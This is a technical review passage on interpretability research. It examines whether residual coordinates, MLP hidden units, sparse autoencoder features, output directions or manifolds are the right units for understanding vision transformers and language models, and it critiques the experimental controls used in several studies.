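*Vision Transformer Visualization* (Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues, 2022) examines residual coordinates directly. At the input, before the network adds the position vector, each of the 768 coordinates comes from a single filter with one weight for every pixel value in a patch. To visualise a coordinate, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied each pixel by its weight and displayed the products as an image. They report that filter 714 activates well on elephants and fish, and filter 732 on dogs and cats.

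These pictures don't show that either coordinate detects animals. A coordinate's value is the sum of all the products, and displaying the products separately leaves much of the original photograph visible. An elephant can therefore appear in the picture even if positive and negative products cancel and the coordinate stays near zero. A random mixture of the filters would presumably also produce pictures with visible elephants. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels with three colours has 768 values, so rotating the 768 filters would not reduce the information they extract.

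For deeper layers, Nguyen and colleagues used the attention weights to combine each coordinate's pictures across patches. This assumes that attention builds coordinate 714 in one layer only from coordinate 714 in the layer before. But a vision transformer's value and output matrices mix the coordinates, and its MLP changes them again. The deeper pictures show where in the image information could have come from, but they don't establish what a single coordinate responds to.

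### What deletion can reveal about axes

A unit can have a clear set of top images without affecting the network's answers. Researchers therefore delete units, usually by setting them to zero for every image, and measure how much accuracy falls. They can delete any direction *v* of length 1 in the same way, by replacing each activation vector *x* with *x* − (*x*·*v*)*v*, which removes the component along *v* and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged.

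Suppose both features in the curve-and-fur layer have mean zero and variance 1, and the next layer uses both. Deleting the curve unit causes a mean squared error of 1 for curve and 0 for fur. Deleting the direction (curve + fur)/√2 causes an error of ½ for each. The total error is 1 in both cases, but deleting the unit confines it to one feature, which is the pattern to look for.

This also holds for wider layers, as long as all directions have equal variance and the damage grows with the square of the change. The total damage from separately deleting each axis in a complete set is then the same for every rotation, so the average effect of deleting one unit can't show whether the native axes are special. Uneven damage can distinguish them, either because a few units matter far more than the rest or because each unit matters mainly for a few classes.

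Unequal variance complicates the comparison between deleting units and deleting random directions. Suppose one of 768 uncorrelated units has a variance of 100 and the others each have a variance of 1. A random direction typically has a variance close to the average of 1.13. Deleting the large unit therefore removes nearly 90 times as much variance as deleting a typical random direction, and could do more damage for that reason alone. A fair control would use random directions with the same variance as the unit, for example by rotating only groups of units with similar variances. Replacing each component with its average rather than zero would also help, since later layers may rely on a constant value, as they do with massive activations.

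#### Overall accuracy and single classes

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, deleted units from several image classifiers. As more units were deleted, networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. Within a network, deleting units that responded mainly to one class reduced overall accuracy no more than deleting less selective ones. This second result seemed to weaken the case for studying highly selective units.

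Overall accuracy can hide large effects on individual classes, though. If deleting a unit makes a network misclassify half the images of one class out of 1,000, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) found in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that deleting any single unit from a convolutional network barely affected overall accuracy but significantly reduced accuracy for particular classes. A unit's selectivity was a good predictor of the damage to individual classes but a poor predictor of the effect on overall accuracy.

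Neither study compared deleting a unit with deleting a random direction of the same variance. Morcos and colleagues tested random directions by adding noise to all units at once, scaled to each unit's variance. But adding noise isn't equivalent to deleting a component, so the results don't show whether deleting a unit differs from deleting a random direction. Zhou and colleagues came closer by evaluating how a random rotation affects the importance of units for particular classes. However, a rotated axis has roughly the layer's average variance, so differences in variance could account for part of any change.

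#### Paths through a vision transformer

In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) chose one MLP hidden unit in every layer for each image and set those units to zero. They call each such set of units a neuron path. In a model with 12 blocks, this affects only 12 of 36,864 hidden units.

They chose one unit per layer, working layer by layer. They tried every hidden unit in the layer together with the ones already chosen, and kept the unit with the highest joint attribution score. To calculate the score, they gradually increased the chosen units' activations from zero to their actual values and recorded how the predicted probability of the correct class changed. For comparison, they also chose units by taking the most active one in each layer, or by using an earlier method based on how strongly units in successive layers influence one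 another. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after deleting the chosen units.

| Model | Most active units | Earlier influence method | Neuron path |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +0.07 | −0.50 | −2.40 |
| ViT-B/32 | −0.15 | −1.24 | −3.81 |
| ViT-L/32 | +0.16 | −1.41 | −5.28 |
| MAE-B/16 | −2.80 | −15.67 | −26.50 |

MAE-B/16 has almost the same structure as ViT-B/16, but it learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images before learning to classify them. Deleting 12 units did about 11 times as much damage in this model. In the first column, deleting the most active units changed the accuracy of the three supervised models by less than 0.2 points, so a large activation isn't necessarily an important one.

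The attribution score multiplies the sum of the chosen units' activations by the sum of their gradients. It therefore includes products of one unit's activation with another unit's gradient, and doesn't measure the effect of deletion. Suppose two units have activations of 2 and 1 and constant gradients of 0.1 and −0.1. Deleting both lowers the predicted probability by 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.1, or 0.1, but their joint score is (2 + 1) × (0.1 − 0.1), or 0. For ViT-L/32 the average score was 1.0086, although a probability can't change by more than 1. Wang and colleagues measured the accuracy figures in the table after deleting the units, so those figures don't have this problem.

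Still, the table doesn't show that the hidden units are privileged. Wang and colleagues searched thousands of units for the ones that most supported the correct answer to each image, so we would expect the selected directions to matter more than average whichever axes they searched. For small changes, deleting a direction *v* from a hidden vector *h* changes the output by about −(*h*·*v*)(*g*·*v*), where *g* is the gradient. These effects add up to −*h*·*g* over all the axes in a layer, so rotating the axes changes only how that total is divided among them.

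The appropriate control would therefore rotate the 3,072 hidden activations in each layer, run the same search over the rotated axes, and delete the directions it selects. If deleting the native units did much more damage than deleting rotated directions with similar variance, that would be direct evidence that the network concentrates its computation in single hidden units. Wang and colleagues compared their paths only with units chosen in other ways, so the size of that difference is unknown.

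Wang and colleagues also found that similar classes tended to use similar paths in ViT-B/16, and they interpret this as a sign that the units carry semantic information. This finding needs the same control, because similar images have similar activation vectors whichever axes are used. Two breeds of dog would probably share many of their most influential directions even after a random rotation.

Wang and colleagues also kept only the five most important hidden units per layer for each class and set all the others to zero. Accuracy was still 54.1 per cent, and they conclude that most hidden units are redundant. However, they chose the units separately for each class and tested them on new images of that class. The correct answer therefore determined which units were kept, and units that push the output towards a class could raise its score whatever the image showed. Keeping the five most active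 units instead gave 53.2 per cent. Measuring redundancy would require keeping the same units for every class and testing how often the network could still tell the classes apart.

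## Neurons compared with learned directions

A researcher can train a second, smaller network to find directions that are more meaningful than a network's individual units. The usual choice is a sparse autoencoder, which expresses each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. These directions look far easier to interpret than the residual coordinates of a vision transformer, but the difference is much smaller for the MLP hidden units of language models.

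### How a sparse autoencoder works

An encoder E turns an activation vector *v* into a list *a* with one number for each learned feature. A decoder D gives each feature a direction and adds these directions together in the amounts listed in *a*:

*a* = φ(E(*v* − *b*)), *v̂* = D*a* + *b*.

Here *b* is a learned offset and φ is usually a ReLU. In the simplest version, training minimises

‖*v* − *v̂*‖² + λ(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + …).

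The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features or using them in large amounts. Other versions drop the penalty and set all but the K largest numbers to zero.

In the first section's pentagon example, a small network stored five features in two dimensions. Rotation can't give each feature its own axis because there are only two axes, but an autoencoder can learn all five directions. If only one feature is active, with strength *s*, its vector has a dot product of *s* with its own direction, 0.31*s* with each neighbour and −0.81*s* with the other two. Keeping only the largest dot product (K = 1) picks the right feature and reconstructs the vector exactly. If two neighbouring features are equally active, the vector lies halfway between their directions, and an autoencoder with K = 1 reconstructs it incorrectly. The method therefore relies on few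 features being active at once.

The penalty also helps when there is no superposition. For the bent pipe at (3, 0), the penalty is 3λ if the autoencoder uses the curve direction, but 4.24λ if it uses axes turned by 45 degrees. As long as most pictures contain either curve or fur but not both, the original directions give the lowest penalty.

Rotating a layer's activations and the autoencoder together changes nothing, as with the learned directions that Colin and colleagues tested. An autoencoder's success on a layer is therefore not evidence that the layer's native axes are special.

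### Residual coordinates in CLIP

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) compares native axes with autoencoder features in CLIP's ViT-L/14. The activations come from the CLS token after four of the transformer's layers and from the output of the final projection, so none of the "neurons" in this comparison is an MLP hidden unit.

The monosemanticity score measures how similar the images that activate a unit are, using another vision model, DINOv2, to compare them. Each unit's activations are first rescaled to range from 0 to 1. The score is then the average similarity across all pairs of images, with each pair weighted by the product of its two activations.

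The best native coordinate scored 0.01 in all five places. When the autoencoder had no more features than the layer had coordinates, its best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.73. A Matryoshka autoencoder, which must also reconstruct the vector from smaller subsets of its features, scored between 0.82 and 0.86. With 64 times as many features, the best score was 1.00 in all five places.

The paper's formula divides by the number of pairs, but these figures can't have been computed that way, because a feature fully active on 1 per cent of images could then score at most 0.0001. The paper's description suggests a weighted average, which would mean dividing by the total weight instead.

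Even with that correction, the score heavily favours units that are usually inactive. Most autoencoder features are exactly zero for most images, so only the images that activate them count towards their score. A residual coordinate takes positive and negative values, and after rescaling, a typical image has an activation of about 0.5. If the values are Gaussian and the extremes lie five standard deviations from the mean, pairs drawn from the top 1 per cent of images make up only about 0.02 per cent of the total weight. The coordinate would therefore score close to the average similarity of random images even if every image in its top 1 per cent showed a koala.

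The best score is also a poor summary of a wide autoencoder, because a feature that responds only to two copies of the same photograph would score 1.00. Pach and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing whole layers. About 90 per cent of the features in a Matryoshka autoencoder of the same width as the layer scored higher than the native coordinates, although this comparison still favours silent units.

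A fairer test would keep only the largest activations of each native coordinate and set the rest to zero. The top 2 per cent would be a reasonable cutoff, because an autoencoder with 1,024 features and K = 20 uses each feature for about 2 per cent of images on average. Applying the same rule to random directions would show whether the native coordinates do any better than random ones.

People's judgements agreed fairly well with the score. Pach and colleagues showed 71 participants the top 16 images for pairs of units and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. The majority choice matched the score in 79.0 per cent of 1,000 questions, and in 93.5 per cent when the two scores differed most. This supports using the score to rank image sets, but it doesn't validate the near-zero scores of coordinates that are active on almost every image.

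Learned directions also lose information. The autoencoder on CLIP's final output explained 66.8 per cent of the variance with K = 20 and 74.9 per cent with K = 50. Native coordinates, or any full set of rotated axes, retain all of the variance.

Pach and colleagues also showed their features can change what a model does. They attached an autoencoder to the vision part of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and fixed one feature at a high value. When they asked for a one-word description of a blank white image, the answer's similarity to the feature's top images rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, images and their correct labels scored 0.283, and random pairs scored 0.185. They didn't report the same intervention on native coordinates or random directions, so the experiment shows the features are useful, but not that they are more useful than other directions.

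Colin and colleagues' human scores for DINOv2 and other vision transformers have a similar gap, because their main experiment tested only learned directions. The vision evidence therefore gives good reason to doubt that individual residual coordinates carry meaning, and the architecture leaves those coordinates free to rotate anyway. But it provides little evidence about MLP hidden units.

### Circuits through MLP hidden units

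Researchers have compared hidden units with autoencoder features in language models by searching for circuits, small sets of units that are enough to produce a particular behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is".

They estimated each unit's influence on this preference from 300 pairs of sentences, kept the most influential units, and replaced all the others with their average activations. On 40 new pairs, they measured

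faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(nothing)),

where *m* is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. If *m* is 4 for the whole model, 0 with every unit averaged and 3 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.75. A good circuit should also be complete, which means that averaging its own units removes the preference.

About 200 hidden units were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits made from the coordinates of the MLP's output, which belong to the residual stream, had to be about 100 times larger. Both sets of coordinates describe what the MLP adds to the stream, but only the hidden units have fixed axes, which the activation function determines.

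The comparison with autoencoder features depended on how Arora and colleagues estimated influence. With integrated gradients, which averages a unit's gradient over several steps between two inputs, circuits of hidden units still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. With RelP, the difference disappeared. RelP treats the attention weights and the gates inside each MLP as constants for a given sentence and calculates each unit's contribution with a single backward pass.

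Arora and colleagues tested every circuit on the original model, so a working circuit of 200 units shows that 200 units can be enough, however they found it. But whether a circuit of autoencoder features could work with even fewer depends on how good the search for those features was. The autoencoders also described the MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream, not the hidden activations.

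"Sparse" also means different things for the two kinds of unit. An autoencoder describes a vector using a few nonzero features. A circuit is a set of hidden units, with all the others fixed at their averages, so the 200 units explain how the model distinguishes these sentences, not everything the MLPs compute. Agreement is an easy case because it requires only a choice between singular and plural.

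As in Wang and colleagues' study of neuron paths, the missing control is the same search on randomly rotated hidden activations.

Arora and colleagues also traced a two-step question, naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 influential hidden units and picked out 23 with informative descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activations of a group changed the model's answer as expected for five of the six groups. Across 50 such questions, scaling just one unit changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. The researchers chose the units and how much to scale them by hand, so these results show that some hidden units have clear roles but don't show how common such units are.

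#### Recurring groups of hidden units

To find out how common neuron-sparse behaviors are, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for them without choosing a task in advance, in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They found the most influential hidden units in Llama 3.1 8B for each of ten million texts and grouped units that were often influential together.

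They then tested each group on new texts. Setting the group to zero had to change the model's next-word probabilities substantially, and keeping the group but setting nearly all the other hidden units in the same layers to zero had to leave the probabilities almost unchanged. They measured the change as a KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

One group of six units makes the model predict a word beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing the group gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only ten of the 86,016 units in the same layers, these six and four generally important ones, gave a median divergence of 0.053.

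The search found thousands of groups, but together they passed the tests on only 10.3 per cent of the new texts, compared with 3 per cent for random groups. A text counted even if a group accounted for only one layer. Groups that accounted for at least 12 layers covered 3.3 per cent. The true coverage could be higher, because the method examined only the last position in each text and may have missed many groups. So far, though, small groups of hidden units explain only a small part of what the model does. The random groups also consist of native units, so they don't show how well rotated axes would do.

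A unit that looks unimportant when deleted alone may still belong to an essential group, which is a weakness of the deletion studies in the previous section. Removing any one of the six units in the "an" group barely changed the predictions, because the others compensated. By contrast, removing a single unit from a group that copies words from earlier in the text raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

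#### Are polysemantic units really mixed?

Nick Cammarata makes a bolder case for neurons in the 2026 essay *Neural networks are already clean*. As Shilov and colleagues summarise it, he argues that many units only look polysemantic because people have missed the connection between the patterns they respond to. On this view, a unit that responds to both cat faces and car fronts may be detecting something they share.

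One can nearly always invent a connection between the inputs a unit responds to after seeing them. A description of the shared pattern should therefore predict the unit's response to kinds of input that were not used to write it. Shilov and colleagues report that Curt Tigges and others took a step toward this with a recent Qwen language model, finding short descriptions that predict when units respond strongly. Zimmermann and colleagues' human study of vision models found that predicting moderate responses is a harder test.

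Other methods use hidden units as building blocks without requiring each one to have a single meaning. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva) factorises the hidden activations into groups of units. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) rotates a unit's weights towards directions that strongly affect a few words and hardly affect the rest, using high kurtosis to detect them. This requires no text. But the vocabulary contains many rare words with distinctive vectors, so almost any starting point might lead to such a direction. Random weight vectors are therefore an important control.

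### Objections to autoencoders

Autoencoders can find features that look interpretable even in a transformer with random weights. This may be because text and images already consist of sparse, overlapping features, and a random network preserves much of that structure. Common summary scores therefore can't establish that a feature reflects something the network learned.

The objection applies to the scores more than to autoencoders themselves. Scores for single units have the same problem, since Zimmermann and colleagues found that the units of an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance. In both cases, researchers can score an untrained network for comparison, or test whether changing a feature affects the trained network's output in the expected way.

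Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starts learn partly different features. One might have a single feature for dogs while the other has separate features for terriers and hounds, and both could reconstruct the activations about equally well. This doesn't make either set false, but it undermines the idea that an autoencoder finds the one set of features the network uses. Hidden units have an advantage here because a trained network has only one set of them, but much of that advantage disappears when the network is retrained. In Nandan and colleagues' GPT-2 models, only about one hidden unit in twenty recurred clearly across random seeds.

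Autoencoders can work less well on MLP hidden activations than on the residual stream. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found many features in MLP layers that were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others never became active. With twice as many features as neurons, sometimes fewer than half were active enough to interpret, which left fewer usable features than neurons. These results come from an early autoencoder design, so newer ones may do better.

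### Directions defined by the output

A language model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its final residual vector with a vector for that word. These word vectors, which together form the read-out, define directions that affect the model's output regardless of the coordinates used for the residual stream. If we rotate the residual stream, the word vectors rotate with it.

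Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, argues that a transformer does most of its computation away from these directions and adds the answer along them only near the end. He trained nine language models with 12 layers and 768 residual coordinates, and reported averages for the five that trained successfully. In every layer, attention's additions to the residual stream were between 75 and 96 degrees from the final prediction.

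Angles near 90 degrees are weak evidence by themselves, because unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Oskin acknowledges this and also intervenes on the model. Attention averages information from different words, and he proposes that keeping this information away from the read-out stops the averaging from blurring the prediction. When he rotated the vectors that attention averages by 10 degrees towards the read-out, the loss increased 64 times as much as it did after a random rotation of the same size. When he also removed the averaging between words, the ratio fell to 1.05.

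The first result shows that the direction of a change matters. The second is less certain, because a transformer whose attention can't combine words may already perform so badly that further damage is hard to detect. Oskin notes a similar problem at 40 degrees, where even random rotations do so much damage that the ratio drops to 16.

His comparison across seeds matters more for the choice of units. After he aligned the read-outs of two models, the directions that represented concepts in one were about 90 degrees from those in the other. He also specified a random set of axes before training, and the models learned to use it with no loss of quality. These results support the view that residual axes are largely arbitrary, and suggest that the word vectors don't reveal which directions represent a model's intermediate concepts either.

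The finding is hard to reconcile with Theus and colleagues' merging experiments. One rotation of the whole residual stream was enough to align their vision transformers, which should not be possible if the output directions and the intermediate concepts need different rotations. One rotation did not fully align their small GPT-2 models, so language models may differ from one another in ways that a single rotation can't remove. Measuring Oskin's angles in vision transformers would show whether they differ from language models.

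*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) makes the read-out more central by defining a prediction direction for each text, which is the vector of the word that the model predicts. Guda removes this direction from the residual vector and sorts what remains by how much it varies between texts. In 18 language models, the most variable part had only a handful of effective dimensions on short factual questions, regardless of model width.

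The prediction direction is slightly closer to the main axes of variation than a random direction would be. It lies 84 to 87 degrees from them, a separation Guda considers remarkable, but in a space of 4,096 dimensions a random direction would lie on average about 89.3 degrees from any given axis. At 85 degrees, the overlap is about seven times as large as chance would produce.

Guda's intervention has a related problem. When he scrambled the most variable part of the vector at every step of generation, the models' text diverged from the original after an average of 1.17 tokens, compared with 22.86 when he scrambled 12 random dimensions. But 12 random dimensions out of 4,096 contain only about 0.3 per cent of the variance, so scrambling them changes the vector far less. Scrambling the most variable dimensions without first removing the prediction direction would show whether that direction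 adds anything.

Guda does report such a comparison for the shape of the representation. Sorting by variance alone reproduced about 80 per cent of the pattern he found on his simplest texts, but only 46 per cent on the most varied ones. The prediction direction may therefore reveal some structure that variance alone does not.

In a vision transformer that classifies images, the equivalent directions are the classifier's vectors for its classes. Each vector is labeled with its class, and the vectors recur across networks because every network has to produce the same labels. But they represent only the output classes, so none corresponds to a curve or texture that the network uses to reach its answer.

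### Concepts that are not directions

The units discussed so far are directions or sets of directions, but some concepts may not fit this form. Suppose a layer represents the orientation θ of an edge as the point (cos 2θ, sin 2θ), so that turning the edge by 180 degrees gives the same point. The orientations then form a circle. No single axis measures orientation, and any rotation of the two axes describes the circle equally well. An autoencoder would probably cover the circle with several features, each responding to a range of orientations.

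In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024) treat a concept as a manifold, a possibly curved region in which activation vectors lie close together. They compared four vision transformers of the same design: one trained on labels, one on captioned images (CLIP), and two without labels, using different methods. From each block, they took the MLP's 768 output values rather than its hidden units. They reduced the dimensions of these vectors while trying to keep neighbours together, found dense clusters, and gave every vector a degree of membership in each cluster.

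One study compared networks by checking whether pairs of image patches that belong together in one network also belong together in another. It found that networks trained with more supervision had less semantic structure in their representations.

This approach doesn't assume that concepts are straight lines, but it makes other assumptions. The compression distorts distances, and Vielhaben and colleagues tuned the clustering settings to produce well-separated clusters. Knowing which cluster a vector belongs to also doesn't show where on the manifold it lies. In the example, the cluster would identify an edge but not its orientation. Vielhaben and colleagues present the method as a way to summarise and compare representations, not to list every feature, and it suits that purpose better than explaining a particular computation.

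### What each unit assumes about axes

| Candidate unit | Assumption | If we rotate the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Residual coordinate | Training aligns features with coordinates that the architecture leaves free | The unit measures something else |
| MLP hidden unit | The activation function keeps features on single axes | The unit measures something else |
| Group of hidden units | Features may be spread out, but over only a few native axes | The group no longer holds the feature |
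| Autoencoder feature | Features are directions, and few are active at once | The feature's direction rotates too |
| Prediction or class direction | The output layer identifies the directions that matter | The direction rotates too |
| Manifold | Similar inputs lie close together | The manifold rotates but keeps its shape |

A random rotation can test the assumptions in the first three rows, because it should make those units worse if the native axes matter. The units in the other three rows would pass this test whether or not they described anything the network uses, so an untrained network and interventions on the output are more informative controls for them.
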